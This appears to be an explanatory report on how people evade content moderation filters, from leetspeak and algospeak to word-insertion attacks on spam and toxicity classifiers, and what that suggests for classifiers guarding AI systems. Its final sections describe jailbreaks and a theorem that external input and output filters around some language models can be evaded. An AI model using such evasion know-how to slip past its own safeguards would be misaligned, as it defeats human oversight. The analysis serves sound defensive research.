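# How users evade social media moderation, and what it suggests about filters on AI systems

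## How moderation filters work and how users write around them

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform break its rules and what to do about them. Large platforms use software for most of this because there is far too much for people to read. Users post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to *How technology detects violations* (2023), a page by Meta, which owns both. Automated filters check posts as they come in, and users who expect a filter to flag their wording change it. They write "unalive" instead of "dead", put a word inside a picture, or agree on a hashtag that outsiders won't recognise.

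This experience encourages the common beliefs that filters become less effective as people learn to get past them and that they only move harmful material from one place to another. Developers of AI systems now place similar filters on their products, so whether either belief is true matters beyond social media.

### A post's route through the checks

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which state law required the company to file, gives a fairly detailed account of these checks and covers the second half of 2025. Because TikTok is describing its own practices, the report is more useful for learning which checks exist than how well they work.

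When a user posts a short video with a caption, two hashtags and a soundtrack, TikTok runs automated checks on it before it goes live. If they find nothing, the video appears. If they find a possible violation, the system removes the video when its confidence is high and otherwise passes it to a human moderator. TikTok lists its methods without giving an order, and several may well run at once, so the sequence below goes from the crudest to the most elaborate.

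The simplest check compares the text with a list of banned words. The most basic version flags those letters even inside other words, so a list containing "butt" will also flag "butter". TikTok uses its lists as a starting point for finding variations, and its staff add new keywords as they come across them. It also blocks or redirects hashtags and searches that break its rules or become "overwhelmingly associated" with rule-breaking content, so a harmless hashtag can disappear because of what other people post under it.

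Hash matching recognises copies of known files. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that a program computes from an image or video. The platform stores the fingerprints of files that reviewers have already judged and compares each upload's fingerprint with them. TikTok does this for child sexual abuse images, using lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Hash matching cannot detect new material. Platforms also run looser similarity checks to find near-copies, but they must decide how similar two files have to be to count as a match. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of an image with a false headline about public health, a screenshot of that image with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a third image in which two changed words make the headline true. A person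 can easily tell these apart, but a matching system misses the screenshot if its settings are too strict and deletes the correction if they are too loose.

Platforms need a classifier to catch new material. A classifier is a program that scores how likely content is to break a rule, and developers train it on examples that people have labelled. At Meta, one model predicts that a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a reviewer. The threshold is the score above which the platform acts.

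Platforms have more recently added LLM moderators, large language models that judge content against a written policy. TikTok says it is only starting to use them. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using them for a second opinion, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which a new system takes over only after it has beaten the existing ones in every test. Meta claims that these systems cope with fast-changing code words, emoji meanings and slang, which would matter a great deal for evasion if true. But the example Meta offers involves no coded language. It is a fake shop that Meta's software spotted from a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address.

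Human moderators handle what the software leaves. At TikTok, they review uncertain cases, user reports, appeals, and videos that have become popular enough to deserve another look. Meta ranks its queue partly by how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule, and gives priority to content that could cause harm offline. Gatchalian (2025) visited TikTok's centre in Singapore and reported, in *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users*, that software automatically removed 85% of the 1.6 million videos flagged each day. That would leave about 240,000 a day for people. Both companies also use moderators' decisions to train their classifiers, so the filters keep changing, which makes it harder to say how long one lasts.

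Removal is only one possible outcome. Meta sorts its actions into remove, reduce and inform. On TikTok, reducing means keeping a video out of the For You feed, where most people would come across it, or making it harder to find in search. Informing means adding a label, a warning or a screen that viewers must click through. Accounts can also lose features, collect strikes that expire after 90 days, or be banned. Reductions are much harder for users to notice than removals. TikTok notifies users when it takes a video down, but they learn that a video is ineligible for the feed through an analytics menu, and only if they have switched analytics on. A creator whose views suddenly drop might therefore suspect "shadowbanning", the users' word for an unannounced restriction.

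### Why the threshold is a trade-off

Because rule-breaking posts are much rarer than permitted ones, most of the posts a filter flags can be permitted, even if it makes few mistakes on permitted posts. In a hypothetical case, users publish 10 million posts, and 10,000 of them break a rule. A filter that catches 90% of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9,000 rule-breaking posts and 99,900 permitted ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be right.

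Each wrongly flagged post is a false positive. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more bad posts through. The middle row of this table is the example just given. The other two rows, also invented, show different thresholds for the same 10 million posts.

| Threshold | Bad posts caught | Bad posts missed | Permitted posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
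| High (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | 7,000 | 3,000 | 4,995 | 58% |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Low (catches 97%, wrongly flags 4%) | 9,700 | 300 | 399,600 | 2% |

Going from the middle setting to the low one catches 700 more bad posts, at the price of roughly 300,000 more mistakes.

Human review can handle some of this, but not much at full scale. Meta's *Detecting violations* puts the number of reviewers for Facebook and Instagram at over 15,000. If a billion posts a day went through the middle filter, it would produce almost 11 million flags, or about 726 per reviewer. Each reviewer would have to check one every 40 seconds for eight hours a day, with no days off. So platforms have to act automatically on a lot of flags, and they will tend to want a high threshold for doing so.

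After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds of its classifier for graphic and violent content. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, reported that the change covered posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages and led the classifier to remove posts with lower scores. According to the Board, as reported in PBS's *Meta's Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*, the change reduced the risk of harmful content but made Meta more likely to delete valuable posts that broke no rule. By 11 December, Meta had not restored the thresholds.

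Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes what looks like a more everyday false positive. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, posted a video with advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok removed it for "violent and criminal behaviour" after an automated flag, then rejected the appeal. This is only Full Fact's account, and a single case can't show how often such errors happen. Still, TikTok says human moderators assess appeals, so if the flag was a mistake, the appeal process failed to correct it.

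A user who disguises a word is trying to push a post's score below the filter's threshold. If the platform responds by lowering the threshold, it will flag more innocent people, and some of them will start disguising their words too.

### From leetspeak to algospeak

People disguised words to avoid moderation before social media existed. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols ("g4m3" for "game"), developed on bulletin board systems, early online forums that people ran from their own computers. Dictionary.com's entry *leetspeak* dates the word to 1980–85 and derives it from "elite". According to its entry *1337*, users of these boards already shortened words for convenience. When administrators cracked down on what they posted, users began adding numbers and symbols, partly to avoid detection and partly just to be different.

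*Hackers, Gamers and Lamers* (Sherblom-Woodward, 2002), a student linguistics paper, describes how users evaded filters on newsgroups, the discussion forums of the early internet. Some administrators filtered out references to hacking, so members misspelled the words, turning "hacker" into "h4x0r". When the administrators added the misspellings to their lists, the members changed them again. Sherblom-Woodward thought that these spellings, known as leetspeak, changed too quickly for the lists to be effective. The paper has no counts to support this, so it is better evidence that the two sides kept responding to each other than that the filters failed.

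According to the same paper, websites offering pirated software used leetspeak to hide program names from the bots that copyright owners sent to find them. But the search engines that customers relied on couldn't match the disguised names either, so customers had to guess the spelling. Sherblom-Woodward suggests that this is probably why the spellings became standard. If that's right, it points to a limit on evasion in general, because a code is only useful if people share it, and once enough people do, moderators can learn it too.

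"Algospeak", from "algorithm" and "speak", is wording changed so that people understand it but automated moderation does not flag it. Wilton (2025), in *algospeak*, an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins.org, found the oldest use in a Twitter post of 13 May 2016. That post likened "social media algospeak" to a talk about filter bubbles, and its author seems to have meant something vaguer than code words. The current sense spread with an article by Taylor Lorenz in the *Washington Post* on 8 April 2022.

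### The families of evasion

Linguists have sorted these disguises in several ways. Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) summarise a scheme of seven strategies in *Among the New Words*, which two of them drew up from TikTok. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, define 11 classes and 33 subclasses by how a writer hides a meaning and how a reader recovers it. Five broad families are enough for judging filters.

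**Respelling** changes a word's letters but keeps its meaning. "Le$bean" for "lesbian" uses a symbol, and "seggs" for "sex" swaps consonants for similar-sounding ones. Researchers call a respelled banned word or hashtag a lexical variant. A platform can add a variant to its list with little risk of catching unrelated posts, since hardly anyone writes "seggs" by accident.

**Substitute words** replace the original word altogether. "Unalive" is the best-known case, but like "seggs", it is easy to block because it has no other use. "Accountant" for "sex worker" is much harder to block, because a platform would also flag people who use the word in its ordinary sense. Some substitutes are also meant to get videos recommended. In January 2025, TikTok users who opposed the new Trump administration started talking about "cute winter boots". According to Wilton, they were exploiting the app's tendency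 to promote videos about products.

**Emoji** can have second meanings, just as ordinary words can. People use the watermelon emoji to show support for the Palestinian cause as well as to talk about watermelons. Hughes and colleagues trace the symbol to 1967, when Israel banned the display of the Palestinian flag, a ban that lasted until the Oslo accords of 1993.

Users can put **words inside images**, where a filter that only checks captions against a word list will miss them. For example, a teacher who expects trouble over the phrase "sex education" might leave the caption blank and hold up a handwritten card. To catch the phrase, the platform needs software that finds the letters in the picture and then checks them, and each step can fail. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, argue that the definition of algospeak should also include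 sounds and gestures, since some of the creators they interviewed had moved on to those.

**Coded hashtags** let a group find its own posts when the platform has blocked the obvious hashtag or might do so. Hughes and colleagues record the example "#seggsuality". The pirates' problem is worse here, because hashtags are meant to be searchable and the platform's staff can search for them too.

Users often combine several of these techniques in one expression. They also disguise words that no filter targets, because platforms publish no list of sensitive words and people have to guess. Hughes and colleagues note that some people censor themselves even on sites that do not monitor text. A code is therefore weak evidence that a filter ever targeted the original word.

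Firoozfar and colleagues tested how well software can now read such codes, using 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky that two trained annotators had labelled by hand. They trained two conventional classifiers and tested them on posts collected through keywords missing from the training data, which is roughly a filter's situation when a new code appears. Both classified about 68% of posts correctly. Three current language models, given a short prompt and four examples, got between 79% and 82% right. Adding the new classification of disguises to the prompt raised this to between 83% and 84%.

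Language models do seem clearly better at this, but they still miss a good deal. Even with the fuller prompt, the three models picked out only 59% to 66% of the individual coded expressions. The numbers also shouldn't be carried over to a real platform, for two reasons. First, almost 45% of the posts in the sample contained coded language, because the researchers went looking for it. When the target is rare, even a decent accuracy produces a large number of wrong flags, as the base-rate arithmetic above shows. Second, the models were detecting disguised wording, which is different from rule-breaking. A sex educator who writes "seggs" is using a code but may not be breaking any rule.

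### Durability, displacement and AI filters

Durability is how well a filter keeps catching what it targets once people adapt to it. If a platform leaves a filter alone after launch, the filter will very likely get worse. If the platform keeps adding keywords and retraining classifiers, durability depends on whether those updates keep pace with users. Klug, whom Iris Pase interviewed for *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, describes the second situation. He says that TikTok soon catches on to a respelling such as zeros in place of the letter O, "so people move to new codes, images or even gestures". This suggests that both sides adapt, but judging durability would also require knowing how much gets through at any given moment.

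Displacement is blocked activity reappearing in another form, place or service. A respelled word is a change of form, and a new hashtag is a change of place. Pase's article cites a harmless change of service at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, whose audience development manager says that topics it does not cover on TikTok go out on its website, streaming platform, podcast and newsletter instead. Measuring displacement requires counting activity at both the origin and the destination. If 100 posts vanish from one platform and 60 turn up on another (invented numbers again), the filter has displaced most of the activity but still reduced the total by 40. Much of such a reduction would come from friction, the effort a leaky filter adds, which deters people who will not work around it.

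These terms make the two beliefs testable. The first, that classifier-based filters wear out, means that their durability is low even with ordinary upkeep. The second, that evasion moves harm elsewhere instead of removing it, means that displacement is nearly complete and friction achieves little. Either could be true without the other. A filter might let a lot of banned content through and still deter most casual users, or it might work for years on one platform while the people it blocks carry on elsewhere.

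An AI filter is a classifier that checks what users ask an AI system, or what it answers, and blocks some of it. When someone asks a chatbot a question, a classifier scores it, and if the score is above a threshold, the person gets a refusal. Otherwise the model writes an answer, which another classifier may score and stop before the person has read it all. These checks are separate from the training that teaches the model itself to decline some requests. An input that gets an AI system to give an answer its safeguards are meant to prevent is called a jailbreak, and it is the counterpart of algospeak on social media. As with social media moderation, when violations are rare, most of what a filter blocks can be harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will block about ten of them for every harmful one it stops.

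## What theory predicts when people adapt to a filter

Developers usually train a classifier on old posts and assume that new ones will look much the same. A moderation filter undermines that assumption, because the people it blocks have a reason to write differently. Researchers have been modelling this problem for more than twenty years, at first mainly for email spam. Their models suggest that a filter can fail almost at once if nobody updates it, but that frequent updates can restore most of its lost performance. Research on crime gives little support to the idea that blocked activity simply moves elsewhere.

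### Filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a defender who runs the filter. The spammer gains something whenever a message gets through but loses something with every change, since a heavily altered advert sells less. So the spammer looks for the changes that would get the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from getting through. The defender loses a little when spam gets through and usually much more when the filter blocks a legitimate message.

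Those losses determine the threshold. Suppose the defender gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message that gets through and loses 10 for each legitimate message blocked. Blocking is then worthwhile only when the odds that a message is spam are better than (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 85%. Dalvi and colleagues also tried penalties of 100 and 1,000, which raise the required probability to about 98% and 99.8%. A higher penalty for false positives therefore makes evasion easier.

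The filter in their experiments was a naive Bayes classifier, then the usual kind of spam filter. It scores each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the scores. A spammer can lower the total by adding words typical of legitimate mail or by replacing suspicious words with synonyms. The researchers simulated both tactics on 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam, and allowed up to 20 changes per message. The table shows how many spam messages the filter missed.

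| Penalty for blocking a legitimate message | No evasion | Words added | Words added, filter anticipates it | Synonyms | Synonyms, filter anticipates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 | 481 | 93 | 408 | 164 |
| 100 | 124 | 481 | 123 | 413 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 481 | 164 | 414 | 229 |

Once the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all the spam. A second filter accounted for this disguise. For each incoming message, it worked out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into that one and included their probability in its estimate. Against added words, it did as well as the ordinary filter had before any evasion, and it blocked no legitimate mail. It regained less of the lost performance when the spammer used synonyms, which replace the words the filter relies on instead of diluting them.

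Dalvi and colleagues also ran the added-words game for many rounds, and the two sides never settled. When spammers overused a set of innocent-sounding words, the filter learned to associate those words with spam. Once the spammers dropped them, the words became safe to use again. The filter's results alternated between two levels instead of steadily declining, a counterexample to the idea that filters must become less effective over time.

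It's a weak one, though, because the simulation makes the task easy for both players. The spammer knows the filter's word scores, and the filter is given the spammer's costs. In the single-round version, the spammer doesn't realise that the filter has adapted. The researchers proved that a stable outcome exists in one simple version of the game and left the general question open.

### What evasion and retraining cost

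Real spammers can't look up a filter's word scores, but they can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an evader could learn this way. They start from the ideal message, the one the evader would send if there were no filter, and put a price on every departure from it:

cost = a₁|x₁ − y₁| + a₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

Here y is the ideal message and x is the altered one. Each x or y is 1 if a given word is present and 0 if it is absent, and each a measures how much the writer loses by changing that word. Someone who wants to write "dead" might lose very little by writing "unalive" instead, but more by using a word that half the audience has never seen.

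The researchers studied filters that add up word scores, and evaders who mind every word change equally. They proved that such an evader can always find a disguise with at most twice as many changes as necessary, using a number of test messages that doesn't grow exponentially with the vocabulary. In simulations with real email, more than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. But the evader typically had to send between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search never got started.

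For a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a figure that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. Without sending any test messages, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer. With test messages, the spammer needed to add only 29 words for one filter and 9 for the other. The filter that took 9 words was the more accurate one, letting through 31% less spam under normal conditions. So a filter's accuracy on ordinary material can be a poor guide to how well it resists evasion.

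How much testing is worthwhile depends on the size of the audience. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting ten million emails through, but think even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Testing on social media is probably riskier, because a removed post can bring a strike against the account, and less informative, because a quiet demotion is hard to detect. But each user probably needs to do very little of it, because users copy each other's codes and one person's discovery can serve everybody.

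The defender's main burden is retraining. Before retraining, the attacks cut the amount of spam the two filters blocked by 63% to more than 99%. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 recent messages, with the spam among them disguised, to the training data and gave them extra weight. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attacks, or slightly more. The researchers called frequent retraining the only effective remedy they had found. They also considered making the filter's answers inconsistent to confuse people testing it, but thought evaders would just send more tests.

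The researchers tested the retrained filters only on the kind of word lists the filters had just learned from, and did not look for new words that would beat them. They say they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. If so, filters can stay effective, but otherwise retraining will only catch lists that spammers have already replaced. Defenders also need someone to find and label the new disguises, which is harder when they are designed to look innocent.

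### How much disguise readers will tolerate

The spam models take as given how much the sender loses by each change to a message. On social media, much of that loss comes from readers no longer understanding the post. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this loss in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They borrow the linguist Herbert Clark's distinction between the people a speaker is addressing and the bystanders who overhear. Algospeak is unusual among secret codes because the bystander it is meant to keep out is a machine rather than a person.

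The model has two curves. As a writer disguises more of a sentence, fewer readers understand it and the filter becomes less likely to flag it. Both curves have an S shape. They start high, stay fairly flat while the changes are few, drop steeply and then level off near zero. The formula for the readers is:

U(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

In this formula, d is the amount of disguise, α is how steeply understanding drops, and β is the amount of disguise at which half of the readers lose the meaning. Fillies and colleagues call this point "Majority Understandable Modulation". Beyond it, further disguise still helps against the filter, but most readers can no longer follow. β is larger for a community that already shares a set of codes, so its members can use more disguise before they stop understanding each other.

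Suppose a post disguised by an amount d has probability U(d) of being understood and probability D(d) of being flagged by the filter. The evader's best choice is the d that maximizes U(d) × (1 − D(d)), which is the chance that the post both gets through and makes sense, if the two are independent.

To test the model, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, and checked that the language model GPT-4o classified all of them as false. GPT-4o also identified the six words in each sentence that mattered most to its classification. A researcher then disguised these words one at a time, up to about half the sentence, using seven strategies that included code words, emoji, paraphrase, abbreviations and several kinds of respelling. Combining the 20 sentences with five levels of disguise and seven strategies produced 700 items.

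Seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and xAI acted as detectors, judging whether each sentence contained misinformation. The same models also stood in for readers by trying to recover the original words, and an answer counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

The paper gives the most detail for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It took about 2.7 code words to halve detection, but only 0.85 to halve understanding. An appendix gives 3.7 code words for detection, which would make the gap wider. One code word reduced correct recovery to about 40%. Paraphrase and emoji also reduced understanding well before they reduced detection. Abbreviations, and respellings that produce another real word, halved both detection and understanding at between four and five changed words.

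By contrast, simpler respellings, such as replacing letters with digits or spelling a word as it sounds, left the text readable at every level in the test. The detector still flagged more than 80% of the sentences in which a researcher had changed letters in about half the words. These tricks are so conventional that they appear many times in language models' training data, though a keyword list might have missed them.

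With the fitted curves for code words, the product U(d) × (1 − D(d)) never rises above about 3%. An evader who changes less than one word on average will be understood by most readers but almost always caught. One who changes three will often get through, but hardly any readers will understand the post. This suggests that code words are useful only when the audience already knows them. For all seven models, it took fewer changed words to halve understanding than to halve detection.

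The researchers conclude that a platform gains when its filter pushes people from paraphrase toward something closer to a fixed code, because people then have to invent the code and teach it to their audience. They also found that a model could often flag a sentence as suspicious without recovering its meaning, so a detector doesn't always need to decipher a code to catch it.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that it had no human readers. Algospeak works because people share knowledge that the filter lacks, and using the same models as both reader and detector removes most of that difference. The reading test is also strict, since a person can follow a sentence without guessing the exact word the writer had in mind. Language models missed many coded expressions in Firoozfar and colleagues' test, which also suggests that they are poor stand-ins for people here. So the study probably understates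 how much disguise real readers will tolerate.

The rest of the design is narrow too. All 20 sentences are in English and about one topic, a researcher made up the disguises instead of collecting them from users, and five levels are few points for fitting a curve. The S shape fitted most strategies reasonably well, but detection fell reliably with more disguise in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and understanding in only 33. The direction of the trade-off seems believable, but the exact numbers of words are not a sound basis for predicting what would happen on a real platform.

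### People who do not bother

The spam models describe one determined evader. A platform has an enormous number of users, most of whom have little to gain or lose from any one post. If people disguise a message only when it is worth the effort to them, an imperfect filter will stop some of them and not others.

The political scientist Margaret Roberts describes this effect in *Censored*, her 2018 book about the internet in China. She distinguishes between fear, which deters people with the threat of punishment, flooding, which buries unwelcome information under other material, and friction, which makes information slower or more awkward to reach. She compares friction to a tax. Anyone with enough time or money can get round the country's blocks by installing a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic past them. Most people don't, because they aren't interested enough in any particular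 piece of information or don't know that they are missing it. The censorship therefore works on most of the population even though it lets a lot through.

Roberts also writes that friction does little to stop people who care a great deal, such as activists and journalists, and that it can backfire if the authorities suddenly block something people use every day. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, many users got VPNs to return to it, and the same software gave them access to other sites that the government had blocked for years.

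This suggests that a filter's effect depends on who wants to get past it. A user whose crude joke is removed may well give up, while a seller whose income depends on reaching customers will look for another spelling. But Roberts's evidence is mostly about people looking for information, and platform filters mostly act on people posting it. Posters have already decided to say something, so friction may deter them less. It could still keep some of their audience away, since people who don't know the new hashtag won't come across the posts.

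### Whether blocked activity moves

Critics of crime prevention have long argued that a better lock on one house sends the burglar to the house next door, an effect called displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American publisher of guides for police, lists five forms of it. Offenders may change the time, place, target or method of their crimes, or commit a different kind of crime. Respelling a word is closest to a change of method, and moving to another platform is closest to a change of place. The centre doesn't count new offenders who take the place of old ones. By the same logic, strangers who take over a hashtag after a platform bans the people who started it would be replacing them, which isn't displacement.

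*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks and better lighting to make particular crimes harder or riskier instead of trying to change the people who commit them. The review found 102 evaluations that looked for side effects such as displacement, with 574 observations between them. According to the abstract of its later version as a book chapter (Guerette and Bowers, 2017), 26% of the observations showed displacement. Another 27% showed the opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls in places or at times that the measure didn't cover. One possible reason is that offenders don't know exactly where a measure stops.

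The 26% is the share of cases in which researchers looked for displacement and saw any sign of it, not the share of prevented crime that moved elsewhere. Only 13 studies allowed a comparison of how much crime moved with how much the measure prevented. In those, when crime did move to other places, the amount tended to be smaller than the amount prevented, so the measure still reduced crime overall.

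The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, a note on the data, explains that the shares come from two people independently judging whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The centre recommends treating the results as a general guide, because many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer and a few reported no data to support their claims about displacement. Studies also miss displaced crime when researchers look for it in the wrong place.

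Research on policing supports this. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed police operations in particular areas and concluded that crime displacement was "far from inevitable". Crime also fell in the surrounding area in most of the cases compared, although the review couldn't test that finding statistically.

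These reviews undermine the claim that displacement must be nearly complete, but there is little reason to apply their numbers to online moderation. A burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to learn new streets and risks, while writing "seggs" instead of "sex" takes a few seconds. Displacement is therefore likely to be greater online, at least to other spellings on the same platform. Moving to another service is harder because users leave their followers behind, so that kind of displacement may look more like what the crime studies found.

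### Adding up the harm that remains

A small formula helps to keep these effects apart. It is this report's own and comes from none of the studies above. If the harm without any filter is 1, then:

remaining harm = (1 − b) + b × d × s

Here b is the share of harmful activity that the filter blocks, d is displacement, the share of blocked activity that reappears, and s is the severity of the reappearing activity relative to the original. The first term of the sum is the harm from activity the filter missed, and the second is the harm that remains from activity it blocked.

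Suppose that a filter blocks 60% of harmful posts (b = 0.6), half of the blocked posts reappear elsewhere (d = 0.5), and each reappearing post does 30% more harm than the original would have (s = 1.3), perhaps because it ends up where nobody moderates. The remaining harm is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.79 of the original, so the filter reduces harm by 21%. These numbers are invented, and the other rows of this table vary them.

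| Case | b | d | s | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that was blocked reappears | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.40 |
| Half reappears and is somewhat worse | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| The same, after the filter has weakened | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| Everything reappears unchanged | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Everything reappears and is worse | 0.6 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.18 |

If a filter has low durability, b falls over time. Friction is the main thing that keeps d below 1. The filter reduces harm as long as d × s is less than 1. If s is 1.3, the filter helps unless more than about 77% of the blocked activity comes back. Above that point, a filter that blocks more posts increases total harm, because each additional blocked post leads, on average, to more harm in its new place than it would have done in the old one.

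Severity can also be below 1. A coded post may reach fewer people or confuse half of those it reaches, and a hashtag that only insiders know is less likely to draw in a curious teenager. If s in the main example were 0.5 instead of 1.3, the remaining harm would be 0.55.

The formula ignores false positives, so a filter could score well on it while silencing many innocent people. It also ignores diffusion of benefits, such as when users never post banned content because they assume the filter would catch it. In practice, b, d and s are all hard to measure, and s is probably the hardest because it requires comparing harm across places that nobody observes equally well.

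### A limit on filters for AI systems

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a kind of impossibility for filters placed around large language models. In its set-up, nobody trusts the model, and a separate filter reads each request before the model does. The filter has to let ordinary requests through, and none of the theory in this section rules out a filter that blocks nearly everything. Its builder can test requests on the model but can't use the model's internal workings. The filter also has to run much faster than the model, because otherwise the developer might as well use the filter as the AI system.

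Their main theorem is that, for some models, no such filter can work. A malicious user of these models can produce harmful requests that the filter can't distinguish from innocent ones. The proof depends on an assumption from cryptography that certain puzzles take a minimum amount of computing time to solve, whatever method is used. Cryptographers widely make assumptions of this type, though nobody has proved them. Two further theorems cover even more powerful filters, but only where the model cooperates with the malicious user.

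Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers. They show that harmful answers can exist which no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. This applies only where harm is difficult to judge, since otherwise, they note, an output filter is trivial to build. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

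In both algospeak and the theorem about requests, the message's intended reader can understand more than the filter can. On social media, readers have shared background knowledge, and in an AI system, the model has more computing power. A filter that uses little enough computation to check everything is likely to have less of both.

Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe, and that developers have to build judgment into the model itself. That goes further than their theorems, which show that troublesome models can exist. The researchers admit that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial in cryptography have later led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. That's a fair reason to distrust anyone who promises a perfect filter. But the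 theorems don't show how often filters fail on the AI systems people use, or how much effort it takes to beat them. In the formula's terms, they rule out guaranteeing a b of 1 for every possible model, but b for a real model could be closer to 0.5 or to 0.99.

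## Controlled tests of filters that read text

Lowd and Meek tested two spam filters with altered messages. From 2017, researchers ran the same kind of test on filters that score comments and social media posts. They took text that a filter flags, changed the wording and counted how much got through. Because only the wording varies, these tests are good for measuring how well a filter catches reworded text, but not for predicting how long it stays effective on a real platform, where the operator updates it and users who keep getting caught can lose their accounts.

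### Respelled insults, 2017 to 2026

In February 2017, Google and its sister organisation Jigsaw launched Perspective, a classifier that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The developers had collected millions of comments and asked panels of ten people to rate them. The *New York Times* planned to use it for a first review of all reader comments. A demonstration website let anyone type in a phrase and see its score immediately.

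*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) tested nine sample phrases from Perspective's website, all insults such as "It's stupid and wrong". Perspective scored them between 79% and 91% for toxicity. After small spelling changes to the insulting words, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. The researchers then kept the original spelling but turned each insult into a harmless statement, such as "It's not stupid and wrong", and these scored between 65% and 84%. A filter that blocked everything scoring above 50% would have let all nine respelled insults through and blocked all nine harmless statements.

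The test used only nine phrases, and the researchers kept trying changes until one worked, so it shows what a persistent person could do rather than how often a casual misspelling gets through. Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings. But a respelling that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so one person could compile a list for others to use.

Hosseini and colleagues discussed three defences. Training the filter on misspelled words would help, but nobody could cover every variant. A spell checker would catch many of the changes, at the risk of more false positives. The third was to block users temporarily after repeated failures, which would make it harder to experiment but wouldn't help the filter read altered text.

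Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran a much larger comparison. They rebuilt seven hate speech classifiers from earlier papers and used four sets of labelled posts, one from Wikipedia and three from Twitter. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad posts caught. When the training and test posts came from the same set, the models scored between 0.63 and 0.87, and the type of model made little difference. On posts from a different set, the scores fell to between 0.11 and 0.51. This was before any attempt at evasion, so a filter can apparently lose most of its accuracy just because people write differently from those in its training data.

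The researchers also gave five of the models tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Four of them wrongly labelled 60% to 77% of these as hate. The fifth got 89% right, but this was because it had learned to treat words outside its vocabulary as a sign of harmless text, and on average over 40% of the words in each tweet were outside its vocabulary. This explains why respelling works so well against filters that read whole words, since a misspelled insult is an unknown word.

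Gröndahl and colleagues then had software alter hateful posts by changing words, changing the boundaries between words, or adding innocent words, the trick used in the spam experiments. Combining two of these methods completely defeated the models that read whole words, severely weakened those that read sequences of letters, and lowered Perspective's scores. The models that read letters held up better throughout. Training on altered text helped only partly.

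A developer can't tell from a single accuracy figure which of these weaknesses a filter has. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) therefore contains 29 tests, each for one thing that a hate speech filter should be able to handle. The team drew on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups to choose them. Some tests use hateful sentences, including ones with altered spelling. Others use harmless sentences that share words with hateful ones, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it, so a filter can't pass them all by flagging more text. The researchers found critical weaknesses in models that were close to the best at the time and in two popular commercial ones.

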